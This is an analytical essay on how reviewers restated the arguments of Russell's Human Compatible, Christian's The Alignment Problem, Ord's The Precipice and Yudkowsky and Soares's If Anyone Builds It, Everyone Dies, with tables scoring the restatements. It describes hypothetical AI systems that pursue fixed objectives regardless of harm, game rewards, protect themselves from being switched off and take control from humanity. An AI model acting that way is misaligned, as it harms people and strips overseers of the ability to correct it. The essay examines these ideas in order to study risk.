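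Vernon correctly reports that a machine doesn't have to be conscious to outsmart people, but he doesn't explain how one would come to do harm. He describes the remedy as programming machines to benefit humans while making sure that what this involves "remains unclear". Russell's machine starts out uncertain and then learns, so its uncertainty is supposed to shrink. Vernon doubts whether people, especially those with the resources to build AI, could live with such open-endedness, which treats the uncertainty as the makers' rather than the machine's. He also says Russell thinks machines more intelligent than us are unlikely this century. Russell does say in a note that he expects superhuman AI to take more than 25 years, but the estimate Dihal repeats from the book is "within his children's lifetime", which seems earlier than Vernon suggests.

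The Next Web restated all three of Russell's principles and connected them to the fault they are supposed to correct. It overstated one point, writing that a superintelligent system fixed on a single goal "will eventually sacrifice the entire human race". Russell's general claim is that almost any fixed objective *can* lead to arbitrarily bad outcomes, though he also writes without qualification that we lose if we put the wrong objective into a machine more intelligent than us.

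Length and purpose help explain this pattern, but expertise doesn't. The reviews by Alexander and in The Next Web were longer than the rest. Mitchell was making her own case and needed only enough of Russell's to argue with. A review on a technology news site kept more of the argument than those by a computer scientist in *The New York Times* and a researcher on AI narratives in *Physics Today*. Six reviews are too few to separate these causes.

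### Two objections that look like misreadings

In *Raging robots, hapless humans*, a review of *Human Compatible* in *Nature*, Leslie (2019) called Russell's examples of superintelligent machines bemusing. He listed a domestic robot that roasts the family cat for a hungry child, a machine that gives everyone tumours and another that suffocates humanity to save the oceans. He wrote that one struggles to find any intelligence in them.

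Leslie gets one of the three examples wrong by treating the cat-roasting robot as a superintelligence. Russell introduces it as an ordinary household product of the future that understands the cat's nutritional value but not its sentimental value. His point is commercial. One roasted cat in the headlines could ruin the whole domestic-robot industry, so manufacturers have good reason to build machines that check first. The example requires a robot with limited understanding, and grouping it with the superintelligences makes the case look sillier than it is.

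Leslie describes the other two examples accurately, and his complaint there is a disagreement. In extracts collected by Book Marks, a review aggregator, he objects that Russell reduces intelligence to instrumental rationality, meaning skill at achieving whatever goals one has. This accurately describes Russell's definition. Leslie thinks the definition is too narrow, and that Russell almost admits this but hedges.

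Russell had already heard the complaint from the psychologist Steven Pinker and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Pinker found it inconceivable that an AI could be brilliant enough to rewire brains and yet blunder so badly about what people meant. Russell answers that the machine may know its plan causes problems for people and carry it out anyway, because nothing in its objective makes those problems count. He draws on the philosopher David Hume, who thought it a mistake to deduce what one ought to do from facts about the world. You can't discover that the aim of chess is checkmate by studying the board and pieces, because the same set can be used for suicide chess, which has a different aim. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. For example, making a self-driving car a better driver won't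 lead it to refuse addresses that are divisible by seventeen.

Leslie rejects a premise that he has mostly restated correctly. His objection can be answered even after accepting his definition of "intelligence". If the word has to include good judgement about ends, then the cancer machine isn't intelligent, but it has still given everybody tumours. To rule out the danger, he would need to show that a machine without that judgement couldn't carry out such a plan.

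Mitchell quotes Russell's example of a climate system that is told to return carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and concludes that the solution is to reduce the human population to zero. She argues that human intelligence is a tightly integrated system, in which reasoning can't easily be separated from emotions, desires and a sense of self. If the same is true of machines, nobody will be able to "insert" an objective into a generally intelligent one. Its goals would instead develop with the rest of its mind, through life in human society, and common sense and social judgement would temper how it pursued them. She acknowledges that she can't prove this.

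Mitchell's central objection again rejects a premise, but two details of her restatement are inaccurate. She says that Russell's imagined machine would lack humanlike common sense, and she opens with the old science-fiction theme of machines that misinterpret what people want. In Russell's account, the climate machine may understand perfectly what everybody wants but not be built to care. Some of his other examples do support her reading, since the cat robot really doesn't understand, and the car driving to the airport takes its instructions too literally. Mitchell also groups him with thinkers who speculate that a machine with human-level intelligence would quickly become superintelligent. Russell discusses that possibility at length, but he also describes how progress might peter out, and says there is no obvious way to prove that an intelligence explosion must occur. Alexander noticed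 that the book doesn't assume an intelligence explosion.

Russell's answer to Brooks and Pinker works less well against Mitchell. She claims that a machine that developed among people would pick up their values along the way. Hume's argument doesn't rule that out, because it shows only that good goals don't follow logically from intelligence. Russell and Mitchell are closer than her article suggests. Russell grants that ignoring obvious signs of human displeasure seems stupid, but he thinks it seems so because people care about one another's preferences and know that they don't know all of them. His principles are meant to build those two traits into a machine. Mitchell expects something like them to come with general intelligence, while Russell thinks engineers will have to put them there. Because she left out his remedy, her readers couldn't see that this was the disagreement.

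### Did anyone take the principles for laws?

Russell's three numbered principles for robots were bound to remind people of Isaac Asimov's laws, which require robots not to harm humans, to obey them and to protect themselves, in that order of priority. Russell tells readers that his principles are a guide for researchers, not laws for machines, and adds in a note that the parallel is entirely coincidental. Unlike Russell's principles, Asimov's laws are commands that don't account for probability, so it is unclear whether a robot may do anything that exposes a person to a tiny risk. Russell also thinks the law about self-protection is unnecessary, since almost any goal will lead a robot to protect itself anyway.

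None of these reviewers confuses Russell's principles with Asimov's laws. Gilbey mentions the laws among the book's references to science fiction and presents the principles separately, as a possible strategy. Mitchell uses Asimov to describe the danger, which is fair, since Russell says that several of the stories show what goes wrong when robots take the laws literally.

*Human compatible book review* (Lovelace, 2021) is admiring, but it comes closest of the reviews to misstating Russell's argument. Lovelace, a data scientist in transport planning who had never read a book on AI before, copied out all three of Russell's principles word for word and correctly concluded that machines should be humble and check in with people. He then suggested telling a machine to proceed with caution and ask if it has any doubts. Russell's robot asks because it is unsure what people want and can use their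 answer, not because it was instructed to ask. To show how instructions can fail, Russell describes a robot whose goal is to fetch the coffee while not disabling its off switch. It leaves the switch alone and surrounds it with a moat full of piranhas. An instruction to be careful would likewise give a machine one more rule to get around. The difference is subtle, and Lovelace's version would still give a newcomer a decent idea of the book.

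Russell worried more about other misreadings. In a section of his seventh chapter titled "Not what I mean", he responds to people who think he wants to install his own values in machines and ask whose values those will be. He replies that he wants no values installed at all, and that a machine could learn a separate model of preferences for each person on Earth. In a note, he says that a 2016 critique in *Slate* rested on a misinterpretation of a journalist's brief interview with him. Dihal retells Russell's story of a World Economic Forum meeting where he gave a rough guess about when superintelligence might arrive and stressed that it was off the record. Within two hours, the *Daily Telegraph* had published it with pictures of Terminator robots.

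None of the six reviewers asked whose values Russell planned to put into the machines. That proves little by itself, but it suggests that the idea that books do badly on feedback needs qualifying. Russell had been presenting his case to live audiences since 2013, beginning with a group of mostly retired people in a London art gallery, so by the time he wrote the book he had heard the common mistakes and could answer them in advance. He also answered the mistake about malice several times, but Alexander still made it.

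### Christian's book and the missing future

*The Alignment Problem* is harder to restate because it has no single argument, and Christian divides it into three parts. "Prophecy" is about systems that make predictions, such as facial recognition or software that estimates whether a prisoner will reoffend. "Agency" is about systems that act and learn from reward, where a program can collect points without doing what the points were meant to encourage. "Normativity" is about attempts to teach machines what people want by letting them imitate us, having them infer our goals from our behaviour, and keeping them uncertain. Much of the work on the last two is Russell's, and Christian describes it.

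In *The Alignment Problem*, Christian makes his argument through the order of the material. As the book goes on, the machines do more, and the gap between the goal people set and the one they meant becomes harder to correct. In his introduction, Christian describes some researchers who are alarmed by the harm AI does now and others who are alarmed by what more capable systems will do later, and he presents them as working on the same problem. A faithful account of the book therefore has to include both groups.

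Shaywitz (2020), in *'The Alignment Problem' Review*, published in *The Wall Street Journal*, opened with a case from the book. In the mid-1990s, developers trained a program on more than 15,000 pneumonia patients to help doctors decide whom to admit and whom to send home. The program rated patients who also had asthma as low risk. This matched the records, because hospitals had treated asthmatics with pneumonia as emergencies and intensive care had kept them alive. But using the rating to decide admissions would have sent these patients home, which could have killed them. The developers had asked which patients tended to survive, but the doctors needed to know which would survive without treatment.

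Shaywitz, a general reviewer, also gave the most exact short definition of the problem. The bookseller Prince Books' page for *The Alignment Problem* reprints a line from his review that locates the problem in the gap between Wiener's "purpose put into the machine" and the purpose we really desire. Russell quotes the same passage from Wiener, and both books share the idea.

jarango's review of *The Alignment Problem* also restates the mechanism well. It describes a world that we are putting "on autopilot" and repeats the book's image of the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to fetching water and can't make it stop. Russell also uses that story and treats it as related to the Midas myth.

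Reviewers restated Christian's points about future AI less well. Publishers Weekly's *The Alignment Problem* describes the book's subject as machines that are steadily replacing human judgement and sometimes decide unreliably, and gives the example of facial recognition that works for one race or gender and fails for another. In *AI Book Review*, the newsletter writer johanosteyn calls the problem "not a theoretical puzzle" and says the book is about credit scores, prison sentences, medical diagnoses and social feeds. Doria's *The Alignment Problem, by Brian Christian*, a summary on a personal wiki, goes further and says that Christian shows alignment as a present failure, not a future risk from superintelligences. Denying the future risk changes Christian's account, though understandably, because he spends far more pages on the present and never builds an argument about superintelligence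 as Russell does.

Other reviewers related the book to their own fields. Grabb (2024), in *The Alignment Problem*, introduced it to forensic psychiatrists as AI was spreading into nearly every profession. A university reviewer, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), discussed it as a book about the future of jobs and took from it the warning that we aren't yet ready to entrust our fates to our models. That warning keeps some of the concern about the future but leaves out superintelligence. The Lieber Institute's *Brian Christian's The Alignment Problem* presented the book to military lawyers as a cautionary tale about autonomous weapons, though the reviewer admits that Christian barely discusses them.

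Superintelligence comes up mainly in responses from people who were already thinking about it. In *Book Review The Alignment Problem by Brian Christian*, posted on a forum for alignment researchers, lsusr looked for mistakes in the book but kept finding that Christian had addressed each apparent omission a few pages later. The reviewer had expected vague abstractions but found ideas that had passed practical tests. The review also discusses the argument that superintelligence is dangerous, and rejects the inference that every superintelligent machine would optimise the whole world. On W. W. Norton's page for *The Alignment Problem*, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Future of Life Institute, describes a book about humanity's road to creating "a successor for itself". Another endorsement on the same page presents the book very differently, recommending it to anyone who influences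 policy "where algorithms are in play".

### What the present-day examples did

Reviewers of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* all knew that he was worried about superintelligence, but several couldn't explain how it would cause harm, or explained it wrongly. Reviewers of Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* explained well how machines go wrong, but often applied the explanation only to existing machines.

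Russell also gives present-day examples, and one of them seems to have helped reviewers restate his argument faithfully. Social media companies set algorithms to maximise clicks. The obvious way to do that is to show people what they like, but Russell says a better way is to change people so that their clicks are easier to predict. Since people with extreme views are more predictable, he argues, the algorithms pushed users towards extremes. Whether or not this happened, the example has the same structure as the cancer machine, but with a less intelligent system. The two reviewers who kept the most of Russell's argument both connected present-day systems to future ones. The Next Web used recommendation systems to show what it means for a machine to maximise a goal regardless of the harm, then extended the point to a superintelligence. Alexander describes Russell moving from systems that optimise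 one easily described quantity to future systems with the same fault.

Russell's fourth chapter covers surveillance, deepfakes, autonomous weapons, lost jobs and algorithmic bias. Most of these are cases of people using AI badly, with machines that do what their owners intend, and he traces even algorithmic bias mainly to the data rather than to a wrong objective. So the chapter doesn't illustrate the King Midas problem, and critics treated it as a rival subject. In Book Marks' extracts, Leslie places the misuses of AI "at the book's heart" and argues that the real control problem is reining in the people who build these systems. Dihal complains that too many authors write about superintelligence when algorithmic injustice is more pressing. Neither reviewer misread Russell here, but both preferred another topic that he had raised himself.

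Alexander also worried that only careful readers of that chapter would notice Russell's caveats about deepfakes and the other scares. If those scares came to nothing, he thought, people might later remember that AI scientists had raised false alarms.

Nearly every example in Christian's book shows the mechanism, which is probably why reviewers restated it so well. But each example is also complete in itself. A reviewer can describe the pneumonia program accurately, add a line about prisons and credit scores, and not notice the omission of much the same step that most of Russell's reviewers dropped. The doctors could look at what the pneumonia program had learned and decide not to use it. Russell's coffee machine has a reason to prevent that, which readers could not guess from the hospital example alone.

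## How reviewers restated the probabilities in The Precipice

Checking a restated probability takes less interpretation than checking a restatement of Russell's explanation of the off switch. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six, and the chance that "unaligned" AI, his word for misaligned AI, will cause one at about one in ten. All ten restatements scored below give the one-in-six figure correctly, and the mistakes are in the wording around it.

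### What the numbers measure

Ord presents the figures as his best estimates and tells readers not to treat them as completely objective or precise. He means them only to show the right order of magnitude, and says each could easily be three times higher or lower. Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, found that margin surprisingly narrow for such a subject. A commenter under the post explained that it probably comes from the halfway point between one power of ten and the next on a logarithmic scale, which is √10, or about 3.2. An estimate off by more than that has the wrong order of magnitude, so the margin mostly repeats the claim that the order of magnitude is right.

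Ord's figures cover permanent collapse and dystopia as well as extinction, because an existential catastrophe is the loss of humanity's long-term potential. In an interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he explained that he dates the catastrophe to when people lose that potential, not when they die. If warming passed a point of no return this century and destroyed civilisation in the next, he would count the catastrophe in this century.

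The estimates also allow for how people will probably respond to the risks. Ord told the interviewers that the chance would be about one in three if humanity carried on mostly ignoring them. He expects near misses with AI and engineered diseases to frighten people into action, which he thinks will roughly halve the danger. He compares the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, of which humanity will probably remove one and could remove both.

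Ord's one in ten for AI combines two guesses. He thinks there is about a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century and, if they do, a 20% chance that they will lose control of their future. It is less clear which disasters he counts as "unaligned AI". Aird listed five kinds of AI catastrophe, including AI that does what a power-hungry owner wants and AI that upsets nuclear strategy as a side effect, and couldn't tell how many of them the figure covers. Reviewers can therefore quote the figure accurately and still leave readers unsure what it includes.

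### How the total adds up

These are the chances of existential catastrophe in Ord's table, for the next hundred years:

| Cause | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks from human activity, such as nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
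| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Exploding stars | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** |

Suppose the risks are independent, so that escaping one makes humanity neither more nor less likely to escape another. The chance of escaping all four of the largest is then

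9/10 × 29/30 × 29/30 × 49/50 ≈ 0.824.

The four largest risks in the table in *The Precipice* give a combined 17.6% chance of catastrophe. The other seven entries raise it only to 17.8%, which is close to one in six (16.7%). Adding up the column gives 19%, which is slightly too high because it double-counts futures in which two of the catastrophes would have happened.

Without AI, the total falls from 17.8% to 8.7%, so AI accounts for just over half of it. Nuclear war and climate change, which many readers would probably guess first, together contribute less than a fifth of a percentage point. If the AI estimate alone changes by the factor of three that Ord allows in either direction, the total can be anywhere from about 12% to about 36%.

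### Ten restatements

The sample consists of ten English-language pieces found through web searches for reviews of the book and for later articles quoting its total. The dated pieces run from March 2020 to November 2025. The sample isn't random, it contains no reviews from academic journals, and no second scorer checked the marks.

Seven of the ten are articles or interviews. The podcast interview by Wiblin and colleagues and Chivers's (2020) review in *The Spectator*, *How close is humanity to destroying itself?*, both came out in the week of the book's British publication. AlterNet published a second interview, *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), in April. The magazine Undark (2020) and The New York Review of Books also reviewed the book. Stern (2023) questioned the figure in *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* after Andrew Leigh, an Australian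 politician, used it in a speech. A geoscientist wrote the seventh, *Ranking of Potential Causes of Human Extinction*, for Risk Frontiers, a firm that models losses from natural disasters.

The other three are single sentences. One is from *The Sunday Times*, which the bookseller NHBS quotes on its page for the book. The others are from Think Theology's *Are We Standing on the Precipice?* and *Book Reviews* (2025), a page on a personal website. These three have no mark for AI's share because a single sentence has little room for a breakdown.

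An error counts only if the writer of the piece makes it and doesn't correct it elsewhere. "This century" counts as a time span even though it ends twenty years too early, because Ord uses the phrase himself.

| Piece | "Extinction" for existential catastrophe | No time span | Personal estimate given as a finding | Total without AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterNet | No | No | No | No |
| The New York Review of Books | No | No | No | No |
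| Undark | No | No | No | No |
| Chivers | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stern | Yes | No | No | No |
| Wiblin and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Risk Frontiers | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| *Book Reviews* | No | No | No | – |
| NHBS | No | No | No | – |
| Think Theology | Yes | No | No | – |
| **Errors** | **4 of 10** | **1 of 10** | **1 of 10** | **1 of 7** |

Half of the pieces make none of these errors. AlterNet restated the number best. It called the number "very rough", explained that an existential catastrophe could be an unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction, and included Ord's one-in-ten estimate for AI. Undark and *The Sunday Times* wrote of civilisation ending, which isn't counted as an error here because it isn't the same as extinction. It isn't quite what Ord meant either, since a permanent dystopia could leave civilisation standing. Undark also converted the total risk into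 an 83% chance of getting through the century. The conversion is correct, but it makes a rough guess look as if Ord had calculated it to the nearest percentage point.

Chivers defined existential risk correctly but was vague about the period. He reported that Ord sees a one in six chance that we won't survive, just after mentioning "the next century or two", so readers could take the period to be twice as long as Ord's. For AI, he gave a one in 20 chance of human extinction, taken from surveys of researchers, and left out Ord's own estimate of one in ten. A reader would conclude that AI makes up less than a third of the total risk. Chivers may also have described the survey result too narrowly. If he meant the 2017 survey that Aird lists in a database of such estimates, the researchers were giving the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, with extinction only as an example.

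The Risk Frontiers article has the most serious mistakes. It says Ord's work "attempts to use objective methods", although Ord specifically asked readers not to treat his numbers as objective. It puts the total natural risk at one in a million per century, a hundred times lower than Ord's one in 10,000. It also concludes that the chance of extinction is one in six "per century", as if the risk were constant, even though it earlier reports Ord's view that the previous century's risk was only one in a hundred.

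Ord's total of "one in six" already allows for humanity's response to the risks, but the only piece to mention this is the podcast, where Ord explained it himself. A reader who lowers the figure on the assumption that people will act in time therefore counts that response twice.

### Why "extinction" keeps replacing "existential catastrophe"

Even people who knew the subject well made the most common error, which was to restate Ord's probabilities as chances of extinction and leave out the other outcomes they cover. Wiblin and colleagues work at 80,000 Hours, a careers charity of which Ord had been a trustee since it was founded, and they had read the book closely enough to copy out 87 facts from it. Their introduction still gives a one in six chance of "being extinguished", and Wiblin described the table to Ord as showing the chances of human extinction. Ord mentioned the other outcomes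 in his reply. Reviewers also referred only to extinction when describing the book as a whole. Raines (2020) wrote in *How to avoid extinction*, for the think tank Chatham House, that the book explores how to do so, and Australian Book Review's *Defending the Far Future* (2020) summed up the book's argument as a warning that we do too little about the extinction of our species.

"Existential catastrophe" needs a definition, unlike the more familiar "extinction". Ord's comparison to Russian roulette, which Chivers, The New York Review of Books and *Book Reviews* all repeated, may blur the distinction because the loser dies. It also works against his caveat about precision, because a revolver has a known number of chambers.

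Replacing "existential catastrophe" with "extinction" always makes the claim stronger, because extinction is only one of the outcomes in the estimate. Ord's table doesn't give separate probabilities for these outcomes, so nobody can say how much stronger. The difference probably matters most for AI. Ord calculated his one in ten estimate from a chance of losing control of the future, which people could survive. In the book he compares an AI that took control to an extremely powerful totalitarian.

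Stern compared Ord's one-in-a-million estimate for asteroids with a calculation by the French scientist Jean-Marc Salotti, who put the odds of an extinction-level strike in the next century at about one in 300 million. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because Ord's also covers comets and collapses of civilization that some people would survive, though this difference may not explain a 300-fold gap.

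In a newer example, *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes a post in which Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Ord also said 10%, but Hubinger's time frame is a tenth as long and his outcome is narrower, so his claim is far more alarming, though still well short of the near-certainty that people attribute to Yudkowsky. Readers who remember only the percentages will think Ord and Hubinger agree.

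The meaning of "x-risk", originally short for existential risk, has been shifting. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, explains it as the risk that AI could kill us all. He says he will use it for extinction, so his readers won't be misled about his argument, but they may well misread Ord afterwards. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, responded to an AI researcher's phrase "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" by asking what could possibly be similarly bad. Ord's answer would be an unrecoverable collapse or dystopia, which would destroy nearly as much of humanity's potential. Philosophers haven't settled the definition either. *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, by Greaves, compares several, starting with extinction and including one based, like Ord's, on lost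 potential.

### Should Ord have given numbers at all?

Stern's main objection, which would stand even if everybody quoted Ord perfectly, is that nobody can check Ord's probabilities against outcomes. We can check a weather forecaster's one in six chance of rain by seeing whether it rained on a sixth of the days with that forecast, but humanity can go extinct only once. Bayesians don't need repeated events, because they treat a probability as a measure of what somebody believes. They still expect evidence to correct the belief, though, and there is very little evidence about extinction. Stern therefore thinks the numbers are useful mainly as a ranking. He also suggests that one in six has the right psychological effect for a public argument, because people might ignore one in 100 and panic at one in three.

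That last suggestion is weak because the total follows from the entries in the table, so Ord would have had to choose all the large ones with the result in mind. The point about evidence is much harder to answer, and specialists share some of the worry. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox found no single best method for estimating such risks and complained that researchers keep repeating badly derived estimates when sounder ones exist. They recommended more structured ways of questioning experts.

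Ord told his interviewers that it would have been "almost irresponsible" to write a book about these risks and describe them only in words. A "serious" risk might be one in a million, like the risk of dying on the drive to the shops, which is still a good reason to wear a seat belt, or it might be vastly higher. He gave his number for each danger because he thought readers would want to know what he believed, and he doesn't claim that his few pages on it would force anyone to accept that number. He also argues in the book that a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at one in 100 should still treat it as a global priority, so his case doesn't depend on the exact figure.

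A ranking without numbers would show that Ord fears AI more than asteroids, but not whether he thinks either is worth spending money on. Numbers also make disagreement visible, which is one reason Aird was glad to have the table. James Fodor, a critic of the book, responded with his own estimate for unaligned AI of 0.05%, 200 times lower than Ord's. Fodor said that nobody should take his figure very seriously and that he gave it largely to show how far apart the two of them were. If Ord had only called the risk serious and Fodor had only called it exaggerated, readers couldn't have told whether they differed by a factor of two or 200.

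The drawback, which Aird raises as a possibility, is that people may fixate on the first number they hear. He also warns in the database that many estimators had probably seen one another's figures, so their agreement is weak evidence. Some estimators admit that their own figures are flimsy. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said he had made up his 10%, and that anyone who asked him again would get different numbers.

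Harford doubts that swapping such figures is a good way to start a conversation about AI. He describes a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power without thinking seriously about what form it would take. Even a perfect forecast wouldn't have helped them foresee laptops and games consoles. This is a better argument against quoting a total probability on its own than against Ord, who spends about 250 pages on what might happen and why. Harford also describes a project that partly avoids Stern's problem by having AI forecasters estimate the chance of smaller AI disasters too, down to a thousand deaths or a billion pounds in losses. People can observe these and compare them with the predictions.

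Ord's defence explains why an author should publish a rough number, but readers may not take it as rough. Six of the ten pieces in the sample conveyed that the number was rough. Four used a word such as "about" or "roughly" with the total, Stern reported that Ord meant only to indicate orders of magnitude, and Ord said so himself in the podcast.

### What Ord has said since

Ord's estimates date from 2020 and cover the period to about 2120. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, he reassessed four of the largest risks. He gave no new numbers, because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none had changed that much, but he did give the direction in which they had changed.

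Toby Ord thought the risk from climate change had fallen. The world was no longer heading for the worst of the standard emissions scenarios, and scientists had narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which makes extreme outcomes less likely. He thought nuclear risk had risen because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last arms control treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in two years, and a foundation that had supplied about 45% of the money for work on nuclear peace had pulled out.

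He saw changes in both directions for pandemic risk. Covid had exposed weak institutions, and AI might help people build dangerous pathogens, but scientists had produced several vaccines within a year, when the previous record was ten years.

His view of AI was also mixed, and he saw no clear direction for the overall risk. The book had concentrated on a scheming agent, and Ord said this scenario didn't directly apply to language models, which aren't agents unless people make them so. They had also been trained on an enormous amount of text about human values, so the remaining difficulty was to make them care about those values. But the largest technology companies had begun to race one another, which he feared would lead to riskier products, though governments had started to pay attention. He also thought at the time that language models might level off near human ability, so the talk is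 a poor guide to how he would rate the risk from AI at the end of 2026.

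## Whether the conditions in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies survived its title

Ord's one-in-ten estimate for AI combines the chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity with the chance that they then lose control of their future. The main claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is conditional and covers only what happens once somebody has built such a machine. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares printed it in two versions.

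*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* states its thesis in its title and, with more conditions, in a bold paragraph on page 7, in the introduction. There, the book claims that everyone on Earth will die if any company or group builds an artificial superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and "based on anything remotely like the present understanding of AI". The book's website repeats the paragraph in *March to Stop Superintelligence*, which asks people to pledge to join a demonstration in Washington.

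### What follows from each version

The title covers every superintelligence, however people build it. The thesis in the introduction covers only those that people build by methods like today's. So the title implies the thesis, but the thesis doesn't imply the title. The difference matters if somebody builds a superintelligence after a great advance in understanding:

| What happens | The title | The thesis |
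|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligence | Untested | Untested |
| Somebody builds it with methods like today's, and people survive | False | False |
| Somebody builds it with far better understanding, and people survive | False | Untested |

Neither version implies that anybody will build superintelligence, and neither gives a date. Yudkowsky and Soares do expect somebody to build it if nothing stops the research, but that is a separate claim.

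People who agree completely with the book can still disagree widely about how likely AI is to kill them, because that also depends on how likely anyone is to build a superintelligent AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, put Yudkowsky's confidence that building one would kill everyone at about 98% in *No, Seriously, If Anyone Builds It, [Probably] Everyone Dies* (2025), a round-up of early reactions to the book. Ord thought there was a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century. If they do it with methods like today's, the two figures together give a 49% chance that everyone dies, almost five times Ord's own estimate. A reader who accepts the 98% but sees only a 10% chance that anyone will build such an AI gets 9.8%, close to Ord's estimate.

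### Who kept the "if"

The journalist Matthew Yglesias recommended the book while saying that he isn't a "doomer", because he doubts that superintelligence is imminent. He endorsed what he called "the conditional claim", that it would be profoundly dangerous to unleash a true superintelligence with current levels of understanding, but he didn't find "the 0% odds of survival" credible. Mowshowitz, who reprinted the recommendation, noted that Yudkowsky and Soares put the odds at something like 0.5% to 2%. The correction is fair, but the book's thesis ends with the words "will die" and gives no probability, so zero is the natural reading.

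Zach Robinson made a bigger mistake by leaving out the book's condition, that somebody has to build superintelligence first. He runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, which turned away from the mass media because they garbled its ideas. In the week the book came out, he wrote on Twitter that its authors were "wrong about doom being inevitable", and that it didn't help to present doom as "a foregone conclusion". One reader replied that the book explicitly denies about four times that doom is inevitable, and another pointed out that the condition is in the title.

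A third reader partly defended Robinson. Yudkowsky and Soares do think doom is almost inevitable *once somebody builds superintelligence with today's methods*, and a moderate could sensibly reject that too. But Robinson didn't write that, and his evidence doesn't bear on it. He cited 2022 estimates, by AI researchers and by people with strong records in forecasting contests, that put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.4% to 3%. Like Ord's, those estimates are totals, so a forecaster who is nearly sure that nobody will build superintelligence this century could answer 0.4% and still accept the thesis.

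Robinson may have been responding to the authors' reputation instead of their book. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review for the legal site Lawfare, opened with a post that Yudkowsky published on April Fools' Day 2022. In the post, which was ostensibly a joke, he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", since humanity obviously wasn't going to solve the alignment problem. Anyone who remembered the post would have expected the book to say that nothing could be done.

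Kevin Roose's *New York Times* profile of Yudkowsky, *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), opens with their first meeting, at which Yudkowsky put the chance that AI would kill Roose at 99.5 percent. This estimate omits the book's condition that somebody builds superintelligence. Taken literally, it would mean Yudkowsky was at least 99.5 percent sure that somebody would do so in Roose's lifetime, because the chance that superintelligence kills him can't be higher than the chance that it is built. That is hard to square with the book, which declines to give a date, or with Yudkowsky's campaign to prevent superintelligence from being built. The figure was more likely shorthand for the conditional estimate, and it matches the top of the range that Mowshowitz reported. Either way, Yudkowsky said it in conversation, and a reviewer who quoted it as the book's estimate would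 be misreporting the book.

Roose described the message of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as a warning that building powerful AI systems will end in disaster. His summary still makes the disaster conditional on building the AI, but it omits the book's limit to current techniques and broadens superintelligence to any powerful system.

Mowshowitz rejects Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence without misreporting it. He states both the condition and the limit, agrees with them, and adds "probably" in square brackets to mark the word as his own. He calls their confidence extreme, though he thinks 98% is "a lot less absurd than 2%".

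Mowshowitz's round-up also includes an argument over whether the book's view is extreme. Joscha Bach, an AI researcher, asked whether anybody could name a more extreme view than "if anyone builds AI everyone dies". Oliver Habryka of LessWrong replied that plenty of people want to ban the image generators already in use, while Yudkowsky and Soares only want nobody to build superintelligence. Bach had replaced the title's "it", which refers to superintelligence, with "AI", which people have already built without everyone dying. The *New York Times* review also misread the condition, complaining that the book never defines "superintelligence" or "intelligence". Steven Adler, whose objection Mowshowitz reprinted, pointed to the definitions on pages 4 and 20.

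Other writers only stated the claim. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics if someone builds it will we all die*, from the University of Texas, quotes the thesis word for word. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* reports that AI companies are trying to build machines smarter than humans at everything and that, if they succeed, life on Earth will end. Publishers Weekly's review describes Yudkowsky and Soares as certain that everyone will die if anyone develops superintelligence. In *Maschine gegen Mensch*, written for the German news agency KNA, Linß (2026) reported that the two want to halt work on more capable AI to avert the threat of extinction, and that they say the hostile takeover will come "mit Sicherheit" (with certainty). Linß also reported, correctly, that Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know when or exactly how it will happen.

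The marks below cover only the sentences where each writer states the book's claim, so a review marked "omitted" may include the condition elsewhere.

| Writer | "If anyone builds it" | Limit to present methods or understanding | Near-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics Unwrapped | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Mowshowitz | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Yglesias | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| The Argument | Kept | Omitted | Kept |
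| Publishers Weekly | Kept | Omitted | Kept |
| Linß | Kept | Omitted | Kept |
| Roose | Kept | Omitted | Kept |
| Robinson | Altered | Omitted | Kept |

Seven of the eight restatements kept the "if", but only three kept the limit. The most likely explanation is that the "if" is on the cover and the limit is on page 7. Eight is a small sample, though, and *Reason*'s first paragraph, which uses "inevitably" twice, would on its own have counted as a second failure to keep the "if".

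### Misquotations of the title

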